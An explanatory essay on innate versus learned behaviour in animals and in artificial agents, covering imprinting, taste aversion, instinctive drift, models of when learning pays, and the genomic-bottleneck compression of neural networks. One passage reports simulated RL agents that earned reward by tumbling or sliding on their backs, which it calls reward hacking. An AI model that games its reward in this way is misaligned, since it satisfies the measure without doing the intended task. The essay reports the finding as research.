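| Behaviour | Present at birth or hatching? | Typical of the species? | Develops without learning? | Withstands changes in rearing? |
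| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Eastern phoebe's song | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Song sparrow's song | No | Yes | No | In part |
| Osprey's fishing | No | Yes | No | In part |
| Human infant's smile | No (fifth or sixth week) | Yes | Yes | Yes, though social life later changes it |
| Mallard duckling's response to the maternal call | Yes | Yes | In part | In part |

*Nature, nurture and the instinct to learn* (Marler, 1999) describes the two songbirds in the table. An eastern phoebe raised alone sings both of its species' songs normally, but a song sparrow raised alone sings slower, simpler songs and has about half the usual number of song types. Playing the sparrow recordings of normal song while it is young prevents this, so most people would say the phoebe's song is innate and the sparrow's is learned.

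Marler then compared song sparrows with swamp sparrows. A wild song sparrow has 10 to 12 song types and a wild swamp sparrow has about three. Growing up alone roughly halved both numbers, so the song sparrows still had about three times as many as the swamp sparrows. All 12 features that Marler compared differed between the species in the same direction whether the birds had grown up in the wild or alone. The size of a sparrow's repertoire depends on what it hears, but the difference between the two species seems to be genetic. Marler therefore recommended asking where differences between animals come from instead of sorting whole behaviours into innate and learned.

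Some philosophers would drop the distinction, an option that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* reviews. The best defence of the distinction comes from Konrad Lorenz, a founder of the study of animal behaviour. He argued in 1965 that if a behaviour fits an animal's surroundings, the fit must have come from either natural selection or the individual's own adjustment. His example was the male stickleback, which attacks objects that are red underneath, as its rivals are, even if it has never met another male. It could not have learned the colour of its rivals from food and water. Later researchers did not replicate the experiment behind this example, but the argument doesn't depend on sticklebacks. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman replied that no sharp line separates experience that informs an animal from experience that merely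 supports its growth, and the ducklings support his view.

Mameli and Bateson thought that "innate" would be a useful scientific term only if the properties it combines usually occur together, which nobody had systematically checked. Lorenz asked where the fit between behaviour and environment comes from. That is still the right question for a designer, who also has to decide what to build into an agent and what to leave it to learn. But the designer has to ask it about each part of a behaviour separately, and several classic experiments separate those parts.

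### A goose without an egg

When an egg lies just outside a greylag goose's nest, the goose stretches out her neck, hooks her bill over the egg and pulls it back towards her. As she pulls, she moves her bill from side to side to stop the egg from rolling away. Lorenz and Niko Tinbergen reported in 1938 that when they took the egg away after the goose had begun, she went on pulling her empty bill back to the nest, but the side-to-side movements stopped.

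Once the pull starts, it continues to the end without further guidance, while the balancing depends on the feel of the egg. Evolution can therefore supply a whole movement with a trigger and a means of correction, much as an engineer might write a routine that starts when a sensor detects an object. The goose needs no reward for each egg she saves. However, her continuing to pull after the egg is gone does not by itself prove that she never learned the movement, since a well-practised habit can also continue when it no longer serves its purpose.

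### A chick's first day

Chicks and goslings learn soon after hatching to follow a particular object, usually their mother. This is called imprinting, and Lorenz made it famous with goslings that followed him. By the tests in the table, recognising the mother is learned, but later experience does little to change it.

Chicks have an unlearned preference for objects that look like a hen. In the 1980s Mark Johnson, Gabriel Horn and their colleagues at Cambridge hatched chicks in the dark and gave them a choice between a stuffed hen and a red box. The chicks came to prefer the hen, though they had seen neither before. A jumbled hen attracted them as strongly as a whole one if its head and neck were intact. Damage to one region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but did not affect their general preference for hens, so the learned and unlearned preferences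 depend on different parts of the brain.

Imprinting also involves a reward. Patrick Bateson and Ellen Reese found in 1969 that newly hatched chicks and ducklings would learn to step on a pedal that turned on a flashing light, the sort of conspicuous object on which they imprint. A chick thus inherits a rough idea of what to look for, a reward for finding it and a short period in which to learn the details from experience. A machine-learning engineer would call the rough idea a prior, an expectation the learner holds before it has any evidence.

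### What rats blame for feeling sick

Priors can also concern which events go together. In *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning* (Garcia and Koelling, 1966), rats drank sweetened water from a spout, and each lick set off a light and a noise. The researchers made some rats ill with radiation or lithium and gave others electric shocks to the feet. They later tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, and the rats that had been shocked did the reverse.

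This crossed pattern rules out the simplest explanations. If rats just noticed tastes more easily, the shocked rats would have avoided the taste too. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the sick rats would have avoided the light and noise as well.

But the experiment lacked control groups, as Domjan (2015) points out in *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect*. Illness might make a rat briefly wary of any new taste, and shock might make it briefly nervous of lights and noises, even if the rat hasn't learned to link the cue with the punishment. Domjan and his student Van Miller found that both effects exist but last less than six hours. They then repeated the experiment with one pairing of cue and punishment per rat. A day later they gave each trained rat the other punishment on its own, so that all of them had experienced both illness and shock. They waited several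 more days before testing. The rats avoided a taste that had preceded illness and a light that had preceded shock, but showed no sign of having learned the other two combinations.

An adult rat might have learned from experience that bad food causes nausea. To test this, Domjan and his colleagues trained one-day-old rats, using the feel of cardboard in place of the light because the pups' eyes had not opened. The pups linked taste with illness and texture with shock, as adults do. But adult rats can link a taste to an illness that starts hours later, while the pups learned only if the injection that made them ill came immediately after the taste. So the bias about causes is separate from the ability to bridge a long delay, and it appears earlier in a rat's life.

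Pain and nausea were punishing for all these rats, but the rats were biased in how they worked out what had caused them. RL agents face the same problem of assigning blame when their reward comes late. A rat that suspects its food may need only one poisoning to find the cause, while a rat that suspected everything it had recently seen and heard would need many.

### Snakes, flowers and borrowed fear

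Animals can also inherit a readiness to learn particular things from others. Rhesus monkeys raised in laboratories typically show little fear of snakes. In experiments published in 1989 and 1990, Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed such monkeys videos of another monkey reacting with terror. They edited the tapes so that the same terrified monkey appeared to be reacting to either a toy snake or artificial flowers. Monkeys that watched the snake version became afraid of toy snakes, but those that watched the flower version did not become afraid of flowers.

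Monkeys could learn to use the same kinds of images to obtain food, so the observers had not simply overlooked the flowers. Monkeys also learned to fear a toy crocodile but not a toy rabbit, so the readiness seems to extend beyond snakes. These monkeys learned to fear snakes easily, but the fear itself was not an instinct, since they didn't have it until they watched the video. A monkey with this readiness can learn to fear snakes without being bitten, and it doesn't come to fear everything that frightens its neighbours.

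### Pigs that would not bank their money

Inherited behaviour can also get in the way of learning. Keller and Marian Breland, former students of Skinner, trained animals for fairs, shops and television. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) reports that they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species, mostly with success. They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food after every four or five coins. The pigs worked fast at first, but over the following weeks they began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with their snouts and toss them in the air. Eventually a pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet and no longer earned enough food in a day. Making the pigs hungrier made the problem worse.

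Trained animals sometimes drift from what they have learned towards the instinctive ways they handle food, a pattern the Brelands named "instinctive drift". A raccoon that had learned to put one coin in a box could not manage two. It rubbed the coins together for minutes at a time and dipped them into the box and out again, much as raccoons rub and rinse food. In another exhibit, chickens were supposed to peck a plastic capsule off a slide, but about a fifth of them dragged it into the cage and hammered it on the floor, as chickens do to break open pods and insects.

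Reward alone should have eliminated these habits, because they all delayed the food. The animals' learning probably caused them. A wooden coin means nothing to an untrained pig, but once the pig has learned that coins lead to food, it starts to treat them as food, and an inherited routine replaces the trained one. That would explain why the habits appeared weeks into training and grew with hunger.

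The Brelands' paper reports problems from their business and had no control groups, so it is weaker evidence than the experiments on rats. It is still good evidence that inherited routines can override the effects of reward. When the Brelands tried to train chickens to stand still on a platform, more than half scratched at it instead, so they added a jukebox and exhibited them as dancing chickens.

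### When experience beats a fixed choice

These animals inherit different mixtures of fixed behaviour and readiness to learn, and a simple model partly explains why. Suppose that in each generation one of two foods is poisonous, and that food A is the safe one in a fraction p of generations, where p is at least a half. An animal with an inborn preference for A chooses the safe food with probability p. A young animal that instead tastes a little of each and follows its experience chooses the safe food with probability r. Selection favours learning only if r is greater than p.

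An animal that combined both sources of information would do no better than one that used only the more reliable source. Suppose A is safe in 90% of generations and experience is right 80% of the time. If experience points to B, the chance that B is really safe is (0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2), or 31%. The animal should eat A whatever its experience has been, so tasting doesn't help it. Learning is therefore worthwhile only if the world changes and experience is a better guide than the record of past generations.

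Dunlap and Stephens (2009), in *Components of change in the evolution of learning and unlearned preference*, tested this reasoning on fruit flies. The flies first encountered two foods, one of which contained quinine, a bitter chemical, and later chose between the foods when laying eggs. By deciding which eggs would found the next generation, the researchers controlled how often the same food was the right choice and how reliably the quinine had marked the wrong one. Over 30 generations, some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it, as the model predicts.

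They then asked whether selection could produce a bias like that of Garcia's rats. In a second experiment, which *Origins of Knowledge* reviews, quinine was paired with a colour or an odour. For 40 generations, some populations of flies lived where odour was a reliable warning and colour was not, and others lived where the reverse was true. The first group became better at learning about odours and worse at learning about colours, and the second group did the opposite. Before this, biologists could only look at an animal's bias and propose a history that would account for it, which Dunlap called "Monday morning quarterbacking" in an interview with her university, UMSL (2014). In this experiment, the researchers set the history themselves and then observed the bias that evolved. These populations can't be studied further because the laboratory lost them when it shut during the pandemic, according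 to its website, Cognition on the Wing.

Some results fit the model less well. In *The Effect of Learning on Experimental Evolution of Resource Preference*, Mery and Kawecki (2004) kept flies in conditions where the same choice was always right, and the flies still evolved to learn better. Under the model, they should have evolved only a fixed preference. But the model describes only where evolution should end up, and until then a fly that lacks the right preference gains from learning, even in a constant environment.

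Learning also has drawbacks that the model leaves out. An animal loses time and makes mistakes while it learns, and the ability itself may use resources needed elsewhere. *Evolutionary ecology of learning* reports that flies that evolved to tolerate poor food as larvae, or to age more slowly, became worse at learning. This suggests that whatever makes a fly good at learning also reduces its growth or lifespan.

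### Lives too short to learn

To see how the length of a life matters, take the gambling problem in Lange and Sprekeler (2020), *Learning Not to Learn*. An agent lives for T pulls of a lever. One lever always pays 0. The other has an average payoff μ, which stays the same throughout a life but varies between lives along a bell curve with a mean of −1 and a standard deviation of σp. Each pull of this risky lever pays μ plus random noise with a standard deviation of σl. Suppose that the agent tries the risky lever n times and then keeps to whichever lever seems better. On average it will earn

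−n + (T − n) × E[μ × P(μ̂ > 0)]

where μ̂ is its estimate of μ after the trials. The first term is the cost of learning, since a trial loses 1 on average. The second is what the agent makes over the rest of its life from having discovered a good lever. An agent that never touches the risky lever earns 0.

Suppose that there is no noise, so that one trial reveals everything, and that σp is 1. The risky lever is then better in 16% of lives. Averaged over all lives, knowing about it is worth 0.083 per remaining pull, so the agent needs 13 more pulls to recover the cost of the trial. With a life of 14 pulls it should learn, and with 13 it shouldn't. The same formula gives the other entries here:

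| Variation between lives (σp) | Lives in which the risky lever is better | Shortest life in which learning pays, without noise | Shortest life in which learning pays, with noise (σl = 3) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 2% | 237 pulls | about 70,000 pulls |
| 1 | 16% | 14 pulls | about 370 pulls |
| 2 | 31% | 4 pulls | about 10 pulls |

Small changes in the environment greatly change how long a life must be for learning to be worthwhile. The bottom row also shows that a fixed choice can be best even when it is often wrong. With noise and a life of eight pulls, the agent should always pull the safe lever, although the risky one is better in almost a third of lives. Lange and Sprekeler conclude that evolution should hard-code both behaviour that always works and behaviour that would take too long to learn.

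They then checked whether training would produce this result without the formula. They trained neural networks with a memory on tens of thousands of lives each. During a life, a network could learn only in context, from its record of recent actions and payoffs. (The outer loop was gradient descent, so it resembled evolution only in being slow.) Under some conditions the networks tried the risky lever and then settled on the better of the two, while under others they always pulled the safe lever, even in lives where the risky one was better. The boundary between these conditions moved with the length of life as the formula predicts.

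Lange and Sprekeler trained 1,000 networks, each with different random starting weights, on a task near the boundary, where learning was in theory slightly better than instinct. Many of the networks learned to explore, but another group never touched the risky lever. Each strategy was better than anything halfway between them, so a network that had started to develop one was unlikely to switch to the other.

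Simulated evolution can get stuck in the same way. In *A neural network model for the evolution of learning in changing environments*, time spent learning reduced the time left for foraging. Random networks gained nothing from learning at first, so the learning period could shrink to nothing before the networks had become good enough to use it. The researchers prevented this by forcing every individual to go through 20 learning episodes for the first 10,000 generations. When they then let the number evolve, learning survived in a wide range of environments. In a later version of the model, *A neural network model for the evolution of reconstructive social learning*, learning tended to evolve when the environment changed more often or by larger amounts, which agrees with the theory. But whether a search finds a learner can depend on where the search starts, as well as on whether learning would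 be beneficial.

Lange and Sprekeler saw a more gradual version of the trade-off in a small maze with three rewards. The smallest was in the same place in every life, the medium one could be in any of five places, and the largest could be in any of eleven. Networks trained for short lives went back and forth to the small reward. Those trained for longer lives looked for the medium one, and those trained for the longest searched for the large one, then kept taking the direct route to it until time ran out. Networks trained for short lives did badly when given more time because they kept behaving as they had in training.

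### What to fix and what to train

An engineer building a learning agent can apply the same tests to decide what to fix in advance, though the choice of reward is a separate decision. Good candidates are facts that hold everywhere the agent will work and responses that have to be right the first time, such as a robot's reaction to losing its balance. Anything that differs from place to place is better left to learning, if the agent's experience is reliable and it has enough time. Without enough time, a fixed default will work better than an unfinished search. The examples of the rats and monkeys suggest a middle option, which is to let the agent learn the answer but build in a bias about where to look for it.

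A fixed routine can take over behaviour it was never meant for, as the pigs' rooting did, so engineers should check what triggers each routine after training as well as before. Lange and Sprekeler also warn about robots that learn in simulation and then adapt to the real world. Engineers want these robots to adapt quickly, because a robot can damage itself while exploring. But training an agent to do well within a short period favours agents that hardly learn at all, and these may never discover the best way to act.

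The calculation is also different for a machine, because an engineer can train one agent and copy its weights. A young osprey does not inherit what its parents learned through practice, so every generation has to learn the same things again, though learning can still influence which genes spread. In the top row of the table, without noise, an agent that lives for only ten pulls should leave the risky lever alone if it is on its own. But if 100 copies all face the same lever, they have 1,000 pulls between them. One trial by one agent loses 1 on average, and sharing the result gains the group about 4.2.

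Copying therefore greatly reduces the need for hand-written instincts. A skill that would take an animal several lifetimes to learn can still be worth learning if enough copies will use it. Each copy has the skill from the start, much like an instinct, although the original had to learn it. This works only for knowledge that is useful to all the copies. A household robot can learn to grip a cup before the factory copies it, but each copy must learn where its owner keeps the cups.

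## How much of a brain's ability can a genome specify?

A genome is far too small to list the connections in a human brain, but it can hold rules for growing them. In fish, at least, such rules can produce working behaviour without practice. Researchers disagree about the cortex, the outer layer of the brain that people rely on for language and planning. Some think it starts with useful inherited circuits, and others think it starts almost untrained.

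### Counting the bits

DNA uses four chemical letters, so each base pair can carry two bits. The human genome's roughly 3.1 billion base pairs can therefore hold about 6.2 billion bits, or just under 0.8 gigabytes. Comparisons between mammals suggest that selection preserves only about 8% of the genome, or roughly 60 megabytes, and much of that has nothing to do with the brain.

In *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2019) compared the size of the genome with the amount of information needed to specify the brain's wiring. He assumed 10¹¹ neurons with 1,000 connections each. Identifying one target neuron takes about 37 bits, so listing all 10¹⁴ connections takes about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The same calculation gives a very different result for the worm *C. elegans*.

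| | *C. elegans* | Human |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genome capacity | 25 megabytes | 775 megabytes |
| Neurons | 302 | about 100 billion |
| Connections | about 7,000 | about 100 trillion |
| Size of a full list of connections | 7 kilobytes | 460 terabytes |
| List compared with genome | about 3,500 times smaller | about 600,000 times larger |

The worm's genome could hold its whole wiring diagram thousands of times over, and worms of one inbred strain have largely the same wiring. The human genome is far too small to hold the brain's wiring diagram, even if the details of the calculation change. If each neuron connected to 1,000 of its 10,000 nearest cells, an efficient list would need less than five bits per connection, but the list would still be about 75,000 times larger than the genome.

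Evolution can produce genomes much longer than ours. The marbled lungfish's is more than 40 times as long, which Zador takes as a hint that a small genome may be an advantage. But a longer genome doesn't necessarily hold much more information, since long genomes consist largely of repeated sequences. In MacKay's model of selection, described earlier, mutations also limit how much information a lineage can maintain, however much DNA it has.

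### Connections and information

The 460-terabyte figure assumes that each connection is listed separately, which is necessary only if the wiring has no pattern. The rule "connect each neuron to its four nearest neighbours" describes a grid of any size, although a full list of connections for a billion neurons would take about 15 gigabytes. Random wiring can also be specified by a short rule, such as "connect to a tenth of the cells nearby", because the particular connections are left to chance rather than inherited. Experience also sets many of an adult's connections, so the genome doesn't need to specify those.

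A genome of 6.2 billion bits can distinguish at most 2 to the power of 6.2 billion wiring diagrams. That is a minute fraction of all possible diagrams, so the genome could not specify an arbitrary one, but it could specify every connection in a diagram that follows rules compact enough to fit in the genome. Dániel Barabási, a Harvard neuroscientist, told PsyPost that development contains enough information to specify every connection and its strength, even in the human brain. He could be right if human wiring follows such rules.

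For such rules to work, a growing neuron needs chemical markers of its type and position. A 2026 paper from Zador's group, whose abstract appears in Neuroscience News, proposes that cells inherit information about position from their ancestors. About 37 rounds of division are enough to produce 10¹¹ cells, so a record of which branch each ancestor took would in principle give every neuron its own label. *The Genomic Code* (Mitchell and Cheney, 2024) describes the genome as a compressed generative model, meaning a system that produces organisms of a certain kind, rather than a blueprint. In their account, genes form a network by switching one another on and off, and natural selection adjusts the strengths of these interactions.

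### Zador's case for inherited wiring

Zador argues that most animal behaviour comes from wiring rules in the genome rather than from a clever learning algorithm. His main evidence is how little time young animals have to learn. A colt walks within hours of birth, and a spider is ready to hunt when it hatches. Even a learning algorithm much better than any known today would struggle to produce these skills from so little experience. Cross-fostering experiments give more direct evidence. Closely related species of deer mice dig different burrows, and pups raised by the other species still dig the same kind as their biological parents.

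He also counts the time spent learning as a disadvantage, but accepts that learning can be worth the time in a changing world. He thinks animals usually inherit a framework that they fill in by learning. Rat pups, for instance, have an innate tendency to map space in the hippocampus, a region important for memory. They form a map the first time they explore outside the nest, and its content depends on the place.

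Zador draws two lessons for artificial networks. A network facing a new problem should build on solutions to earlier ones, but only a compressed part of those solutions should pass from one network to the next, because the part that passes is more likely to be general. Designers should also search for better wiring patterns. His example is the convolutional network, which applies the same small filters all over an image and is partly based on the visual system.

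Zador also predicted that only a machine structured like a brain could do what people do. In 2019, networks were far behind a four-year-old in language and reasoning. Language models have since passed that level by a wide margin, with an architecture that draws little on the anatomy of the cortex. His narrower claim, that a small genome can hold much of what a large network needs, is easier to defend because he and his colleagues later tested it.

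### Growing a large network from a small one

*Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) models the genome as a small network that generates the weights of a large network, which does the task. The simplest task was recognising handwritten digits. Every neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. For an input neuron, five bits give the horizontal position of its pixel and five give the vertical position. The small network takes the labels of two neurons and outputs the strength of the connection between them. Running it on every pair of connected neurons generates all the weights.

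Training alternates between the two networks:

1. Start the large network with random weights and train it briefly, on 10,000 images.
2. Train the small network to predict the new weights from the neurons' labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with those predictions.
4. Train the large network briefly again from this new start, and repeat the cycle 500 times.
5. Generate the large network one last time and test it with no further training.

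The small network has too few weights to memorise the large one, so it can only reproduce wiring with some regularity. Over many cycles, this pushes the large network towards solutions that are accurate and regular.

| Task | Weights and biases in large network | Compression | Accuracy before training | Accuracy of fully trained network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 322-fold | 94% | 98% |
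| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 636,010 | 1,038-fold | 79% | 98% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 92-fold | 76% | 89% |
| Colour photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1,369,738 | 361-fold | 56% | 89% |

Guessing would give 10% accuracy on either task. When the researchers shuffled the generated weights for the digits, accuracy fell to that level, so the small network had captured the arrangement of the weights and not just their typical sizes. The method also worked with RL, where a network for the video game BeamRider kept nearly all its skill at about 3,500-fold compression.

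These ratios are less impressive than they look, because the large networks were much bigger than their tasks required. A linear classifier with under 8,000 weights gets about 92% of the same digits right. The ratios are also far from the 600,000-fold gap in the human case. Shuvaev and colleagues point out that doubling the number of neurons adds only one binary digit to each neuron's label, so the smallest possible genome grows with the logarithm of the network's size. But a genome that small is only enough to give each neuron a distinct label, and may not be enough to make the neurons do anything useful.

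The experiments also provide little evidence about whether natural selection could find such a genome. Both networks learned by gradient descent, and the small one copied weights that the large one had learned, whereas genes cannot copy what a brain has learned.

### A head start and its limits

On the photographs, the generated network started with higher accuracy but then improved no faster than an ordinary network that had reached the same accuracy, so it had inherited some skill but no greater ability to learn.

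If Zador is right, a bottleneck should help most on new tasks, because it lets through only what is general. The evidence is mixed. A network generated for handwritten digits learned to recognise clothing slightly more slowly than one with random weights. Transfer from the photographs to pictures of house numbers went much better. The compressed version did as well as a direct copy of all the weights, and both cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one.

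The first layers of an image network detect simple features such as edges, and the last layers combine them into categories. When the researchers transferred only the first layer, the compressed version reached 50% accuracy in 3.2 passes, compared with 4.8 for direct copying. Transferring only the last two layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. So compression helped with features the two tasks shared, but it didn't make the specialised layers more general.

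Ordinary RL often taught a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah to tumble on its head or slide along on its back, which earned plenty of reward. Compressed networks generated through the bottleneck ran normally. When the researchers raised gravity by half, both kinds of network did badly at first, but the compressed ones recovered much faster because they had no odd tricks to unlearn. The compression here was only 4.9-fold, and the learning curves come from four training runs, so the result is promising evidence, but not proof, that simple wiring discourages reward hacking.

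### Cell types and repeated modules

Brain development is partly random, so genetically identical animals end up with different wiring. *Stochastic Wiring of Cell Types Enhances Fitness by Generating Phenotypic Variability* (Lachi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) added this randomness to the algorithm. Neurons are grouped into cell types, the genome stores only an average and a spread for the connections between each pair of types, and each weight is drawn at random from that distribution. On both image tasks, this version did worse than the original at low compression and better at high compression. In movement tasks, even without compression, a simulated four-legged "ant" earned only about 75% of the standard agent's reward and HalfCheetah about 45%. Performance dropped sharply at around 16 cell types, which suggests that a network needs some minimum variety of them.

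Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck*, used a small network to generate the links between copies of one module. The linked modules had to report whether the most recent digits in a stream contained an odd number of ones, and each added module handled a longer stretch, up to 40 digits. The number of weights to train stayed almost constant as modules were added, whereas it grew with every module when the links were trained directly. The generated networks also withstood random damage better when the modules were small. But some small networks took a long time to start learning, depending on their random starting weights.

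Unlike both groups, Stöckl, Lang and Maass searched for genomes by evolution, as *Building functional and mechanistic models of cortical computation* (2025) describes. They applied evolution strategies to the probabilities of connection between cell types, and the resulting networks could control movement without learning. A search without gradients can therefore find compact wiring rules that work, at least for small networks.

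### Does the cortex start untrained?

Byrnes thinks Zador wrongly treats the brain as a single thing. In *“Learning from scratch” in the brain* (revised 2026), he proposes that the cortex, striatum and cerebellum, which make up about 90% of the human brain, are useless to an animal until they have learned something. In his view, the hypothalamus and brainstem, the core of what he calls the steering subsystem, work from the start and account for whatever a newborn can do. For example, Zador cites the way mice run from a looming shape overhead as an innate response. Byrnes agrees that it is innate but places the whole circuit in the brainstem.

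On this view, the genome would still supply the cortex's learning rules, its large-scale wiring and settings such as how fast each area learns, so the cortex would not be a blank slate. But the genome would not supply useful content. Before learning, the cortex would resemble a neural network with random weights, which produces nonsense despite its carefully designed architecture.

Studies of newborns give this view some support. John Morton and Mark Johnson, who had worked on the chicks described earlier, argued in 1991 that structures below the cortex mainly control what newborns perceive and do. Byrnes also cites a 2023 review by Blumberg and Adolph, which concludes that the cortex does not control movements of the eyes, face or limbs at birth and takes over slowly from the first year onwards. The chick results are consistent with this, since only the chicks' learned preferences depended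 on the damaged part of the forebrain.

Research on the brain's cell types supports the same conclusion. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, report that recent atlases of the mouse brain show the cortex, striatum and cerebellum to be built from many copies of a few types of neuron. The hypothalamus and brainstem have far fewer neurons but many more types, most of them found in only one small area. If a new cell type requires additional genetic information and another copy of an existing type requires almost none, then most of the genetic information specifying cell types is for the hypothalamus and brainstem. The small amount of information needed for extra copies could also explain how the human cortex grew to twice the size of a chimpanzee's in only six million years. The data on cell types are strong, but the conclusion about learning is an inference,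 because neurons of the same type can still inherit different connections, as the labels in the bottleneck algorithm illustrate.

Byrnes's most specific argument is about the cerebellum, whose 50 billion granule cells mix incoming signals in many combinations. He thinks the mixing is random at small scales, partly because a genome could hardly specify the wiring of so many cells and partly because similar cells are wired differently in genetically identical fruit flies. If so, no inherited circuit could interpret the output, and the next layer of cells would have to learn what each combination means. This would also explain why evolution might not have given the cortex even a few ready-made circuits, such as the edge detectors that every sighted animal needs. But only some areas of the cortex have granule cells, so the explanation doesn't cover all of it.

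The best evidence that a genome can build complete circuits comes from *Functional neuronal circuits emerge in the absence of developmental activity* (Barabási, Schuhknecht and Engert, 2024). Zebrafish larvae turn to follow moving stripes, a reflex that stops them from drifting in a stream. From 36 hours after fertilisation until the sixth day, the whole period in which these circuits form, the researchers kept larvae in an anaesthetic that blocks nerve impulses. After the drug washed out, the fish turned the right way 75–90% of the time, compared with about 97% for normal fish, and their neurons responded to the direction of movement as those of normal fish do. But they swam less than half as often as normal fish, perhaps partly because their bodies had developed abnormally.

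This experiment rules out learning as the source of the reflex, including learning from spontaneous activity before the animal can see. It supports Zador's view of what wiring rules can achieve. It doesn't refute Byrnes, because the reflex runs mainly through the midbrain and hindbrain, where he expects innate circuits. The equivalent test on the mammalian cortex would be much more informative, but blocking all nerve impulses throughout a mammal's development would kill it at birth.

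It is easy to read too much into other findings on the cortex and hippocampus. A 2026 study described in Live Science's *The brain's memory center doesn't start as a blank slate, study suggests* found that part of the hippocampus began with too many connections and became sparser. A dense network need not contain any useful knowledge, so this finding is compatible with learning from scratch. *Cortical territories compete in developmental space race* (Barker, 2026) reports that competing genetic programmes set the sizes of sensory and association areas, which is the sort of architecture Byrnes expects the genome to supply. Dueweke, writing for the Allen Institute, instead describes evidence for the role of experience: new types of cortical cell keep forming after birth, especially around the time an animal's eyes open. Experience may therefore shape the cortex, but the cortex could still have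 been useful beforehand.

Overall, the evidence suggests that the cortex starts with little useful content, though it may have some. Monkeys raised without seeing a face still prefer faces when they first see them, and nobody has ruled out a role for the cortex in this preference.

### What fits and what does not

The human genome is too small to hold an encyclopaedia's worth of facts. The text of English Wikipedia takes more than 20 gigabytes even when compressed. Even a language model with a billion weights, stored at one byte each, would not fit in the genome, which is one objection to equating pretraining with evolution. People have to learn their vocabulary, the faces they recognise and the layout of their town from experience.

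But the genome has plenty of room for instincts. The small network that generated a digit reader with 94% accuracy had 1,973 weights, which take up about 8 kilobytes. The 60 megabytes of the genome that selection preserves could hold more than 7,000 such networks, so even a tenth of that space could hold hundreds of reflexes of similar complexity. Learning rules and architecture take even less space, because one description can apply to billions of neurons. Rewards can also be compact when they depend on signals available at birth, such as a sweet taste or a drop in blood sugar.

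The arithmetic therefore shows only that whatever is innate must have a short description, as many useful things do. It doesn't establish how much of behaviour is innate.

### Should engineers impose the same limit?

Engineers don't need a bottleneck to pass on what a trained network has learned, because they can copy its weights in full. A full copy is better for an agent that will do the same job as its predecessor. The bottleneck reduced accuracy on the photographs from 89% to 76%, and the researchers still had to train the large network to get the small one.

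Compression is more attractive when a network will have to learn a new task. The faster learning from a compressed first layer, and HalfCheetah's recovery under stronger gravity, suggest that compression can remove features that fit only the original task. But these experiments compared compressed networks only with uncompressed ones, so they don't show that generating weights from neuron labels works better than simpler methods, such as deleting the least important connections, which can remove 90% of a network's weights with little loss. Compression could also save storage. In Diamond's article for Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, Shuvaev suggested that a phone could run a large language model by decompressing it one layer at a time.

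Handwritten code for training a neural network usually takes up far less than the genome's limit of 60 megabytes. Programmers can use the remaining space for whatever they want an agent to have from the start, and unlike evolution, they can add a few gigabytes of facts.

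## What happens when learned improvements can, or cannot, be inherited?

Ospreys don't inherit the fishing skills their parents learned. Learning can still guide evolution, because an animal that inherits most of a useful behaviour and learns the rest leaves more offspring than one that never completes it. Biologists call this the Baldwin effect, after James Mark Baldwin, who proposed it in 1896. People can also pass on what they learn directly, by teaching one another, and a machine can copy the weights that another machine learned. Human abilities grew enormously once culture began to accumulate, and researchers disagree about whether AI could go through a similar surge.

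### Twenty switches

Most biologists paid the effect little attention until *How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) demonstrated it in a simulation. The organisms have brains with 20 possible connections, each controlled by one gene. A gene can fix its connection correctly (1), fix it wrongly (0), or leave it for the organism to set (?). The brain is useless unless all 20 connections are right.

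Harvey (1993), in *The Puzzle of the Persistent Question Marks*, sets out the details. There are 1,000 organisms, and each gene starts as ? with probability one half and as 1 or 0 with probability one quarter each. During its life, an organism sets its undecided switches at random up to 1,000 times and stops if it finds the right combination. Its chance of becoming a parent is proportional to its fitness,

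F = 1 + 19(1000 − i)/1000

where i is the number of the trial on which it succeeded. An organism born with every connection right has a fitness of 20, and one that never succeeds has a fitness of 1. Children inherit a mixture of their parents' genes, including the ? genes, but none of the settings their parents learned.

Without the ? genes, there are 2²⁰ (about a million) possible brains, so a random population of 1,000 has roughly a 0.1% chance of containing the right one. Hinton and Nowlan's search never succeeded under these conditions. Even an organism with the right brain would have had trouble passing it on, because mating with a different partner breaks up the combination of genes, and on average fewer than one of its children would inherit it whole.

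With the ? genes, about three of the first 1,000 organisms have no wrong gene, though each of these has around 13 switches to set. The chance that at least one of them finds the combination during its life is about 40%. Learning also rewards organisms for being close. Harvey calculated the expected fitness of an organism with some undecided genes and the rest correct:

| Undecided genes | Possible settings | Expected fitness |
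| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 19.96 |
| 5 | 32 | 19.4 |
| 8 | 256 | 15.2 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 7.9 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 3.1 |
| 15 | 32,768 | 1.3 |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 1.01 |

An organism with 11 undecided genes has an expected fitness 58% higher than one with 12, so selection can now favor gradual improvements. The wrong genes disappear within about 20 generations, according to *Cooperation as well as learning* (Houghton, 2024). By then the simulation has produced only 20,000 organisms. Hinton and Nowlan concluded that in a search this hard, a learning trial can be almost as useful to evolution as a whole new organism, and it takes far fewer resources.

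The right answer never changes here, but learning still helps because evolution would otherwise have no way to find it. In the model of safe and poisonous foods, by contrast, learning was worthwhile because the right answer kept changing.

Houghton showed that grouping organisms can also provide the slope, without learning. He removed the ? genes and put organisms into random groups of four. A group succeeded if, for every gene, at least one member had the correct version. The average number of correct genes rose quickly to 16 and then slowly towards 20, because a group of organisms averaging 16 correct genes already succeeds 97% of the time.

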